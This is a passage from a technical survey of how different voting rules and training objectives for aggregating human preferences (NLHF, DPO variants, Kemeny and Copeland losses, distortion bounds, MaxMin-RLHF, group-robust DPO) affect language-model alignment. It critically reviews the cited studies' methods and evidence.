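NLHF differs from ordinary DPO in more than its voting rule. Calandriello and colleagues distinguish three features: learning from the current model's answers (online training), adjusting both answers in a pair at once, and blending the reference policy into the opponent. Ordinary DPO has only the paired adjustment, RLHF has only online training, and Nash-MD has online training and blending. If Nash-MD outperforms DPO, any of these differences could be the reason.

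They also show that some of the methods are closely related. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) usually trains on a fixed set of comparisons and favours answers with high Borda scores. If the current policy generates both answers in every pair instead, the average training update is the same as in self-play in the NLHF game. According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues' summary, this online version of IPO beat RLHF in experiments, again on summarisation with PaLM 2 as judge.

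Sampling new answers from the model during training can also change the voting rule in DPO. In the running example, gentle advice leads only while refusals are common enough in the sample. As annotators compare the new answers, the model soon refuses less often, and blunt advice takes the lead. With β at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, online DPO settles at 86 per cent blunt advice, 13 per cent gentle advice and 1 per cent refusals, instead of almost always giving gentle advice. As β approaches zero, the distributions where online DPO settles become maximal lotteries.

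This doesn't happen if a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted beforehand supplies the labels, because its scores don't change with the policy. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the ordinary RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO in that case. So new answers change the voting rule only if a person, or a model that can represent pairwise preferences, compares them.

Experiments on newer models mostly don't test how people's preferences combine. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) cites preference cycles as a reason for its method. In the practical version, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a stronger model adds one, and a rater scores them all. The model is then trained with DPO on pairs whose scores differ by enough. But a single rater who gives each answer one score can't produce a cycle on a prompt, and with only one rater there is no disagreement between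 people.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this procedure in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* and describe it as an iterative, online form of DPO. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000, and used GPT-4o as both the stronger model and the rater. They measured success by the win rate against GPT-4o on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length because AI judges tend to prefer longer answers.

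| Model | Before training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 45.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8% | 18.4% |

These are large gains, but GPT-4o was also the judge, and Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges favour models trained on their own output. Each result comes from a single run in 2024. In separate tests, the score fell by 6 to 10 points when the procedure left out GPT-4o's answers, left out pairs from earlier rounds, or accepted only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer won. Changing the number of fresh answers per prompt from one to seven changed the score by at most 2.1 points. The gain therefore seems to depend heavily on how the procedure builds its training pairs, including its use of a stronger model's answers. Tsai and colleagues also tried online DPO, the most useful comparison, but it ended below the starting model, so they drew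 no conclusion from it.

Methods that keep a single score per answer can do about as well as Nash methods. Tsai and colleagues report published scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 of 44.7 per cent for SimPO, a relative of DPO, and 42.6 per cent for INPO, a Nash method. Both scores are for versions of Llama 3 8B, though training began from different starting points. Tsai and colleagues also cite research that attributes much of the advantage of online training to fresh samples. A direct test of the voting rule would need annotators who disagree in known ways, with the same data, sampling and amount of training for each rule. The colour experiment comes closest in its choice of voters, but none of these studies ran such a test on ordinary conversation.

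### Losses for Copeland's and Kemeny's rules

Developers could also keep the reward model and change the loss that fits it. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose one loss for Kemeny's rule and another for Copeland's. Let Δ be the score of one answer minus the score of its rival, and let *s* be 1 if the annotator preferred the first answer and −1 otherwise. The losses for one comparison are

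$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Kemeny}} = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s\Delta}{T}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Copeland}} = -s\,\tanh\!\Big(k\big[\sigma(\Delta/T) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$$

The constants *T* and *k* control how sharply each loss distinguishes a win from a defeat, and λ keeps the scores from growing without limit. When *T* is very small, the Kemeny loss is close to 0 if the scores agree with the annotator and close to 1 if they don't. The total loss is therefore close to the number of disagreements, which Kemeny's rule minimises. In the running example, the Kemeny loss ranks the answers A, B, C. This approach works even when only one person labels each pair, unlike replacing conflicting labels with the majority's verdict.

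The Copeland loss matches the rule it is named after less closely. An and colleagues prove that it puts any single pair in the order the majority prefers, but they don't prove that minimising it across many pairs gives Copeland's ranking. When *k* is large and λ is small, each comparison adds about −1 if the scores agree with the annotator and 1 if they don't, so this loss also counts disagreements and follows Kemeny's rule. In the cycle at the start of this section, Copeland's rule ties all three answers, but the loss would favour the ranking B, C, A. If λ is large and every pair appears equally often, the scores stay small and the ranking becomes Borda's.

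An and colleagues tested the losses only on synthetic preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, giving each alternative a score that could be adjusted independently. The Kemeny loss produced rankings much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley-Terry training did. The Copeland loss found the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority, but was less reliable near ties. A stable majority is also when the Copeland and Kemeny rules are most likely to agree. The experiments didn't involve training a language model or using human judgements, so they show that the losses can change a ranking, but not how they would affect a chatbot.

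### The costs of majority-based training

Majority-based methods are harder to optimise. With *T* at 0.1, the gradient of the Kemeny loss is about 5,500 times smaller for a pair whose scores are one point apart in the wrong direction than for a pair with equal scores, so early mistakes can persist. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is largest for the pairs whose scores are furthest apart in the wrong direction.

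NLHF's target moves as the policy changes, and NLHF also needs more comparisons. Scoring eight answers takes eight uses of a reward model, but comparing every pair takes 28 uses of a preference model. The convergence guarantee for Nash-MD can also be weak in practice. After *T* steps, it limits the KL divergence between the policy and the equilibrium to 8/(β²(T + 1)). With the β of 0.008 and the 10,000 steps in Munos and colleagues' experiment, the limit is about 12.5. If a prompt has only three possible answers, giving each an equal chance, with no training, guarantees a divergence of at most 1.1. The guarantee for Nash-MD also applies only to the exact algorithm, not to the sampled version that trains a language model.

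*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) aligns the model as it answers, so developers don't have to retrain it. Its experiments used 100 prompts from each of three datasets, with a language model as judge. With 100 prompts, a win rate has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points, so the experiments can detect only large differences.

A maximal lottery can also give different answers to people who ask the same question. That may be fine for a poem, but it is harder to defend for a question about medical treatment. Randomising doesn't remove the disagreement either, since in the cycle above, 70 of the 100 annotators would rather have C whenever the model outputs A. Developers can also undo the lottery by accident if they set the model to always choose its most probable next word, a common way to make answers consistent.

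When there is a Condorcet winner, the problem with a maximal lottery is lack of variety, because it always chooses that winner. With a 55 to 45 split and no cycle, the unpenalised equilibrium never chooses the minority's favourite. Munos and colleagues suggest that NLHF may represent diverse preferences better than RLHF, but their example is a cycle, where the equilibrium gives the favourites of three groups similar chances. Halpern and colleagues describe "preference collapse", in which strong optimisation amplifies majority views and narrows what a model says. This can be a side effect of training under Borda's rule, but a maximal lottery is meant to produce it whenever there is a Condorcet winner.

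In the running example, changing the rule replaces the compromise answer with the one that the minority likes least. NLHF has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility among methods that use only anonymous pairwise comparisons, but a high average can still leave a minority badly off. The KL penalty reduces the effect by keeping some of the reference policy's variety, though how much this helps the minority depends on the answers the reference policy already produced.

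## How much do users lose when they are asked only to compare answers?

Guarantees like the one for NLHF concern average utility, so they matter only if average utility is worth raising. The best-known argument for adding up people's utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility, that the group's preferences obey them too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite the theorem to justify the utilitarian sum, because under these assumptions the group must rank answers by

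$$W(y) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(y)$$

with a fixed weight *w<sub>i</sub>* for each person.

To see why, suppose one answer is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, another is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and a compromise is worth 0.5 to each. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the compromise and a coin toss between the other two answers, so the group must be indifferent too. By the axioms, the group values the coin toss at the average of its values for those two answers, so it must value the compromise at that average as well. A sum meets this requirement because it gives all three answers a value of 1, but maximin does not, because it gives the compromise 0.5 and each of the other answers 0.

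The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the axioms to the group. If the first two answers are equally good overall, the axioms imply that the coin toss is no better than giving Ann her favourite, even though the toss would give Bob a fair chance.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. If we double all of Ann's utilities, they still describe the same choices, but her influence on the sum doubles unless we halve her weight. Setting the weights therefore requires comparing Ann's gains with Bob's, and the economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation could settle such a comparison. Harsanyi thought that people make these comparisons all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's place. Developers can't avoid choosing weights, since counting every label equally is also a way of setting them. Most of the results below assume a common scale from 0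 to 1 for everyone's utilities and give everyone the same weight.

### What the same rankings can hide

Here are two populations with exactly the rankings of the running example, where A is blunt advice, B is gentle advice and C is a refusal:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population: utility to each of the 55 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First population: utility to each of the 45 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
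| **First population: average** | **0.33** | **0.725** | **0.09** |
| Second population: utility to each of the 55 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Second population: utility to each of the 45 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Second population: average** | **0.595** | **0.2175** | **0.09** |

A rule that uses only rankings must treat the two populations alike. Picking A gives the first population less than half the average utility it could have had, and picking B gives the second little more than a third. A developer who knew that the real population was one of these two, but not which, could hedge by giving A 54 per cent of the time and B otherwise. Either population would then get 71 per cent of its best achievable average.

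Noisy choices contain some of the information about strength of preference that rankings leave out. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with η = 4.6, A wins 34 per cent of its comparisons with B in the first population and 67 per cent in the second, so the better answer now wins most comparisons in both.

Win rates still don't measure average utility exactly, because the logistic curve flattens out. With the same η, someone who values one answer 0.5 above another picks it 91 per cent of the time, and someone who values it 1 above picks it 99 per cent of the time. The second person's preference is twice as strong but adds only slightly more to the win rate. If the curve were a straight line, win rates would measure differences in average utility exactly. Halpern and colleagues point out that with any other curve, two populations can have the same win rates but different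 average utilities, even when there are only two answers.

### How large the loss can be

Distortion, as described earlier, is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and what a method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that users always get at least half of what was achievable. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated it for annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model, each with their own utilities between 0 and 1. They proved that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

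$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

even with unlimited data. For large η this is about η/2. NLHF achieves it exactly. Without a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion is at most D(η)², and for large η it is at least about η.

| η | Chance that someone picks an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of NLHF (the best possible) | Upper limit for RLHF, with no KL constraint |
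|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as annotators become more consistent. When annotators are very noisy, their choice probabilities fall on the nearly straight part of the logistic curve and reflect the strength of their preferences almost perfectly, but a developer needs far more labels to see the pattern.

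The proof that no method can do better uses a population in which a few people care a great deal and everyone else barely cares. When η is 4.6, the small group is 2.3 per cent of people. They value one special answer at 1 and the others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. When the special answer is compared with another, the small group picks it 99 per cent of the time, and the large group picks the other answer only 51 per cent of the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits 50 to 50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.023 and the others 0.0098, but the comparisons don't reveal which answer is special, so any method will almost certainly miss it when there are many answers.

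NLHF's guarantee has a short proof. Write U for average utility, L for the slope of the logistic curve at zero (1/4), and ℓ for its average slope between zero and η. Gölz and colleagues show that straight lines with these slopes bound every win rate:

$$P(y \succ z) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \eta\,\big(L\,U(y) - \ell\,U(z)\big)$$

The NLHF policy wins at least half the time against every rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Applying the inequality to these two policies gives 0 ≤ L·U(NLHF) − ℓ·U(best), so the best policy's average utility is at most L/ℓ = D(η) times that of the NLHF policy. The proof for RLHF needs the inequality twice, and each use contributes a factor of D(η), because a Borda score compares an answer with the answers developers sampled, not with the best policy.

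### How the reference policy makes RLHF's worst case much worse

NLHF's guarantee survives a KL constraint, as noted earlier. For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues proved that distortion can then grow exponentially with η.

In a milder case of the problem, again with η at 4.6, 95 per cent of users value answer Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0. The other 5 per cent value Y at 1 and X and Z at 0. X beats Y in 68 per cent of their comparisons, but Y beats Z in 5.9 per cent and X beats Z in only 4.8 per cent. Suppose Z makes up 98 per cent of the sampled answers and X and Y 1 per cent each. Nearly every comparison involving X or Y is then against Z, so Y earns a higher reward than X.

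This does no harm if the policy can switch to Z, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy splits its answers between X and Y and gives Z so little probability that the KL constraint rules it out. RLHF then moves towards Y, which has an average utility of 0.05, when it could have moved towards X, which has 0.19. The ratio of these utilities is 3.8, already well above NLHF's limit of 2.3. NLHF avoids the mistake because it compares X and Y directly.

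The construction requires sampled answers that are very different from the reference policy's own. This could happen when developers train on comparisons of other models' answers. Gölz and colleagues left open the question of how bad RLHF can be when developers sample from the reference policy itself.

They also consider what happens when developers don't draw the two answers in a pair independently, for instance by pairing certain answers more often. RLHF's distortion then has no limit, whatever the value of η. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' comparisons, because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

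### From the worst case to ordinary cases

A worst-case bound gives little information about the typical loss. In both populations of the running example, with η at 4.6, equal sampling and no KL constraint, NLHF and RLHF each choose the answer with the highest average utility. Users therefore lose no average utility under either method, although the worst-case bounds are 2.3 for NLHF and 5.5 for RLHF.

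Distortion is a ratio, so it can also make a small loss look large. In the population with the special answer, the ratio is 2.3, but users lose only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. If the zero point were 0.1 lower, the two averages would be 0.123 and 0.110, and the ratio would fall to 1.1. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so treating 0 as "no value" is an extra assumption.

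The bounds are more useful for comparing methods. NLHF's limit holds for any population, reference policy and way of sampling pairs, and RLHF's doesn't, so a developer who knows little about the users has a reason to prefer NLHF. Gölz and colleagues didn't train any models, and this difference isn't evidence that models trained with RLHF serve people badly on average. A 2026 follow-up that Haghtalab co-wrote calls RLHF "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner" in its title.

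The guarantees also depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption that people choose less consistently when they care less. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. People choose equally consistently in both cases, even though much more is at stake in the medical one.

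### Learning more from each person

Developers could avoid some of the loss by asking each annotator for slightly more. The smallest addition is a second comparison, with a record that the same person made both. In the population with the special answer, single comparisons can't identify that answer, however many are collected, because every pair splits evenly. But the people who love the special answer tend to choose it over one rival and then over another. If people's errors are independent, the same person picks it both times in 25.6 per cent of cases, against 25 per cent for any other answer. Detecting such a small gap would take tens of thousands of people.

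According to Halpern and colleagues, two research groups have proved a general result of this kind for people whose utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features. With two comparisons per person, and under mild conditions, the data identify the full distribution of types of people. A developer could then maximise any social welfare function, including ones that care about inequality. (Gölz and colleagues' lower bound still applies to RLHF and NLHF in this case, because neither method uses the link between one person's answers.)

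Asking people to pick the best of three answers works similarly. The choice shows that the same person prefers one answer to both of the others, which separate pairwise labels from different people can't show. According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that such choices identify essentially everything about people's utilities, again under assumptions about the structure of those utilities.

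The time an annotator takes to choose can indicate how strongly they prefer an answer, because people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. The label leaves this information out, and recording the time requires no extra questions. Federico Echenique and colleagues have developed methods for using response times. They are a rough signal for long texts, though, since a slow annotator may only be taking time to read the answers.

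Halpern and colleagues' theorems establish what an ideal learner could infer from enough data using these approaches, but they do not show that a chatbot trained on the data would serve people better.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked for the strength of preferences directly. They were concerned with trade-offs between prompts, which arise even when there is only one person to please. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another polishes the style of two other answers, each worth 0.2. The first model is far better, but the second wins on two prompts out of three. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the best available model, because comparisons don't show how to make such trade-offs. Training makes them anyway, and in a DPO run they found that the loss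 on 27 of 100 test examples ended higher than it began, although the overall loss fell.

Their remedy comes from experimental economics. Annotators saw two answers and stated how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace one with the other. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset, and said that each took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than an ordinary comparison. The reward model then learns to predict the amount *w* instead of the winner:

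$$\min_r \sum \big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

Whitfill and Slocum also derived a version of DPO that does the same without a separate reward model. With enough data and accurate answers, either version finds the best model.

On judgements held out from training, this version of DPO predicted the stated amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than ordinary DPO, so the amounts aren't just noise. But the test was lenient, because only this version had been trained on amounts of money. The researchers also fine-tuned language models on the data, and report that these did better on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers, than models trained only on comparisons. So cardinal feedback has at least been used to train a model, which isn't true of most proposals in this area. The benchmark results don't show that a diverse group of users would be better off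 on average.

Whitfill and Slocum say they optimise the preferences of one party, the developer, and don't combine those of a population. Using their method for a population would bring back Robbins's problem. They divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale. Suppose one person would pay $10 for better medical advice and $1 for better style, and another would pay $1 and 10 cents. After the division, their amounts are identical. That is fair if the second person is poorer, but wrong if they care less. We can't tell from the amounts which is true. Five annotators are also too few to represent a population.

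### Changing the estimator instead of the question

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, keep ordinary comparisons and change how the reward model learns from them. They begin with an account of what goes wrong in RLHF. Suppose each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and write θ for a person's weights. The fair target is the average of θ over the population. If the feature differences between sampled answers follow a normal distribution, Bradley-Terry training instead finds a vector proportional to

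$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[v(\theta)\,\theta\big], \qquad v(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[p\,(1-p)\big]$$

where *p* is the probability that the person picks the first answer in a pair. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and about 0.01 for someone who chooses the same way 99 per cent of the time. Training therefore gives less weight to people with firm preferences. Aouad and colleagues say that it ignores those with the strongest preferences altogether, but this overstates their own result. As a person's preferences get stronger, *v* shrinks only in proportion, so the person's influence levels off at a ceiling and doesn't vanish.

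The Sign Estimator replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with

$$\min_r \; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[s \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big]$$

where *s* is 1 if the annotator preferred *y* and −1 if they preferred *z*. Only the direction of each predicted preference counts, so a confident mistake costs no more than a narrow one. Aouad and colleagues proved that the result ranks answers by average utility if people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average. Symmetry means that for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount. The majority's choice between two answers is then also the one with the higher average utility. Economists often make this assumption, because it holds in the standard model in which people's weights follow a normal distribution. The estimation error shrinks with the cube root of the number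 of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

Minimising this loss means choosing scores that contradict as few labels as possible. If each answer has its own score and developers sample every pair equally often, this is Kemeny's rule. The Sign Estimator comes from econometrics, but researchers had already proposed Kemeny's rule for RLHF. The estimator is hard to optimise for the same reason as the Kemeny loss described earlier.

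The symmetry assumption fails in the cases where average utility and majority rule differ most. One example that Aouad and colleagues use against RLHF has two options. Suppose 70 per cent of people gain 1 from the new option and 30 per cent lose 10. The average change is a loss of 2.3, but with η at 1 the new option wins 51 per cent of comparisons, so RLHF ranks it higher. The Sign Estimator would make the same mistake, because it follows the majority of labels.

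Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated people calibrated to real users, without requiring their preferences to be symmetric. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63 degrees with the usual method to 41 degrees, and the share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the population's average preference from 12 to 8 per cent. These gains are useful for such a small change to the loss, but they were measured on the fitted utilities, not on the answers of a model trained on them.

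### How one person's labels affect other users

Every label also changes the answers that other people receive. Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a way to calculate the effect, assuming that utilities are weighted sums of features and that the model always chooses between two answers. Let α be the difference between the two answers' features, and let a model with weights θ pick the first with probability σ(α·θ). They summarise the model by its impact,

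$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\,\big(\sigma(\alpha\cdot\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\big]$$

Person *n*'s gain from the model, compared with tossing a coin for each choice, is θ<sub>n</sub>·ψ.

They proved that RLHF has the same impact as a much simpler procedure, which picks a random annotator for each choice and follows that person's decision. This holds if training and use involve the same mix of choices. If annotator *m* supplies a share λ<sub>m</sub> of the labels on every choice, it follows that person *n*'s gain is

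$$\sum_m \lambda_m\;\theta_n\cdot\psi(\theta_m)$$

Each term is the gain that person *n* would get from a model that copied annotator *m*, multiplied by *m*'s share of the labels. The term is negative if *n* and *m* tend to want opposite things.

If annotators always follow their rankings when choosing between blunt and gentle advice, the model gives blunt advice 55 per cent of the time. If the developer shifts ten percentage points of the labels from the 55 per cent who prefer blunt advice to the 45 per cent who prefer gentle advice, the model gives blunt advice 45 per cent of the time. In the first population from the table, each person who prefers blunt advice loses 0.01 and each person who prefers gentle advice gains 0.1, so average utility rises by about 0.04. In the second population, the first group loses 0.085 each and the second gains 0.02 each, so average utility falls by about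 0.04. Reweighting the data can therefore help or harm users even when the labels are the same.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their framework to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving-car dilemmas and chatbot answers. For the chatbot data, they fitted preferences over 15 features for each of 2,387 annotators, then calculated how each would fare under different methods, without training a language model. People mostly differed in how strongly they felt in the kidney and food data, but wanted different things in the self-driving-car and chatbot data. Following a random annotator can in theory lose almost all the achievable welfare when a small group cares intensely and the majority leans weakly the other way. None of the four datasets showed this pattern, and the loss was limited. This is some of the better evidence that the worst cases are unusual, but the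 strengths of preference came from Bradley-Terry models, which here means assuming that people who choose consistently care more.

In the chatbot data, both RLHF and the policy with the highest average utility left some annotators worse off than if the model had picked its answers at random.

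## Should training protect the worst-off group?

If maximising average utility can leave some people worse off than random answers would, developers may want an objective that gives extra weight to those who fare badly. The choice of objective affects which advice wins in the second population from the previous section. There, blunt advice (A) is worth 1 to each of the 55 annotators who prefer it and 0.1 to each of the other 45, while gentle advice (B) is worth 0.15 to each of the 55 and 0.3 to each of the 45. A has the higher average utility, 0.595 to 0.2175, and the higher Nash welfare (the geometric mean), about 0.355 to 0.205. Maximin selects B, because the lowest utility is 0.15 under B and 0.1 under A.

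Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, treat all three as members of one family:

$$W_\alpha = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

When α is 1, this is the average. It approaches Nash welfare as α approaches 0, and the lowest utility as α falls towards minus infinity. In this population, A scores higher than B unless α is below about −1.1, so B wins only under objectives that give much more weight to low utilities than Nash welfare does.

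Leximin refines maximin by breaking ties. If two answers leave the worst-off person equally badly off, it compares the next worst-off, and so on. For example, if one answer gives everyone 0.1 and another gives one person 0.1 and everyone else 1, maximin ranks them equally, while leximin ranks the second higher.

### What each objective costs

A policy can also mix answers, giving A some of the time and B the rest. The table shows the best mix under each objective, using expected utilities and no KL penalty.

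| Objective | Share of blunt advice | Utility to each of the 55 | Utility to each of the 45 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Nash | 75% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Maximin | 14% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

If the maximin policy replaces the utilitarian policy, each of the 45 people gains 0.17 and each of the 55 people loses 0.73. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who didn't know what position they would hold in society would protect the worst one. Harsanyi replied that they should treat every position as equally likely and maximise the average. Rawls meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, where a bad position can ruin a life, so his argument is weaker for a chatbot's tone than for its medical or legal advice.

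Maximin can also give a tiny minority something close to a veto. Suppose we add a 101st annotator, who gets a utility of 0.05 from a refusal (C) and nothing from either kind of advice. The maximin policy now refuses about 95 per cent of the time, because this person is worst off under almost any other policy. Average utility falls to 0.11. Leximin gives the same result, since it uses other people's utilities only to break ties. The Nash policy would refuse only about 2 per cent of the time, because maximising Nash welfare keeps everyone's utility above zero where possible but otherwise gives one person in 101 little influence.

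### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trained language models with a maximin objective. They begin by arguing that a single reward model can't represent groups that want different things. If group *u* supplies a share *s<sub>u</sub>* of the labels, the pooled data show only the weighted average of the groups' preferences:

$$P(y \succ z) = \sum_u s_u\,P_u(y \succ z)$$

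A reward model fitted to this average differs from one fitted to group *u* alone. When rewards are weighted sums of features, the two models' weights are at least ε(1 − s<sub>u</sub>)/4D apart, where *D* is an upper bound on the size of the features. With two groups, ε measures how far apart their preferences are. This minimum distance is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

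The paper uses this to derive a lower bound on a group's loss when the policy trains on the pooled reward, and calls the result an impossibility theorem. (The proof should use the square of ε(1 − s<sub>u</sub>) but uses the unsquared value, so the stated bound is too high.) The theorem measures the loss against a model built for that group alone. If groups want opposite things, any shared policy, even one trained with several reward models, will do worse than that model for at least one group.

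Keeping the groups separate still preserves useful information, as a small example from Zhong and colleagues shows. Half of a population values three answers at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Every pooled comparison splits evenly, so one reward model can't tell the compromise from the two extremes. With a reward model for each half, a developer restricted to a single answer can see that the middle one gives everybody ½. (If policies can randomise, tossing a coin between the extremes gives everybody the same expected utility, so maximin has no reason to prefer the compromise.)

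MaxMin-RLHF has to find the groups before it can serve them. Developers choose how many groups to look for and start with a reward model for each. The algorithm then repeats two steps until the groups stop changing:

1. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model makes that person's recorded choices most probable.
2. Refit each group's reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it.

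This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is hidden. It needs a record of which annotator made each choice, but not anyone's age or nationality. The result also depends on how many groups developers look for. If they look for two and the population contains three, at least one reward model has to average over people who disagree.

To train the policy, the algorithm calculates the current policy's expected reward for each group, picks the group with the lowest, and runs a PPO update to increase that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty. It then checks again which group is lowest. Group size does not affect this step.

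The lowest reward identifies the worst-off group only if the groups' rewards share a scale, and Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. In the running example, the scores of the 45 people would fit their choices equally well if 0.2 were added to each, but the maximin choice would change from B to A. The published algorithm has no step that puts separately fitted rewards on a common scale. The gaps between a group's scores are also unreliable, because they reflect how consistently people choose, and people who choose more consistently don't always have more at stake.

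### How well did it work?

In a small test, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews using the IMDb dataset. A majority group, with 80 per cent of the data, preferred positive reviews, and a minority group preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. The majority's preferences came from a sentiment classifier and the minority's from the length of the text, so neither came from people. The two aims are also easy to combine, so the test doesn't show what happens when one group's gain is another's loss.

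The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with opposed instructions, such as choosing the answer that a primary-school pupil could easily understand or the one that only a PhD student in the field could. Each group had 40 users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The algorithm sorted all of them correctly by its fourth round. This is encouraging but not surprising, because everyone in a group followed the same one-sentence instruction.

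When ten users wanted simple answers for every one who wanted expert answers, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 72 per cent of the time and the minority's 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original model. The figures are win rates for the two groups in each pair, and in the last column the group named first is the majority.

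| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, equal groups | One reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Concise / very informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the ten-to-one policy by about 10 to 15 points for the minority and doesn't appear to do worse for the majority. But its reward models seem to have been trained on equal numbers of users from each group, so it is fairer to compare it with the single reward trained on equal groups. Its advantage over that baseline is 2 to 8 points for the group named second and less than 2 points for the other. Each test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of up to 14 points.

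It is also unclear why the majority seemed to lose nothing, since an answer can't be both friendly and unfriendly. Training may have improved the answers in ways that both groups liked, which would raise both win rates against the original model without settling the conflict between the groups. The results show that this method can train a seven-billion-parameter model, but they are weak evidence about how real groups would fare.

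### Naming the group in the prompt

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use DPO instead of separate reward models, and add the name of the group to each prompt. They minimise the loss of whichever group the policy currently fits worst:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_g\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

where *D<sub>g</sub>* is the data from group *g*. Each group has a weight, which grows as its losses accumulate, and examples from groups with larger weights change the model more. A correction for the amount of data stops small groups from being neglected simply because they supplied fewer examples.

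This involves no compromise between groups, although it resembles maximin welfare. A model that knows which group is asking can give blunt advice to the 55 and gentle advice to the 45. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the ideal policy is the same with or without the maximin step, because improving one group's answers doesn't make another's worse. The weights matter only because a real model has limited capacity, data and training time, and may learn some groups' preferences less well.

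A group can also have a high loss because its members disagree, rather than because the policy serves them badly. If they split evenly on every pair of answers, no policy can get their average loss below 0.69, whereas a group that splits 90 to 10 can reach 0.33. The algorithm could therefore keep adding weight to the divided group even when only the other group's loss can still be reduced.

The main test used Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and survey answers from people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred answer was the most popular option in that country and the rejected answer was a random other option. Averaged over five runs, the method reduced the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-fitted country, compared with ordinary IPO. However, treating the most popular option as the whole country's preference leaves out the views of every minority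 within it.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that a pure maximin objective may be too conservative and hurt average performance. They propose mixing the average loss with the worst group's loss, using a weight that developers can adjust, but leave open how to set that weight.

### Learning several groups' preferences from limited data

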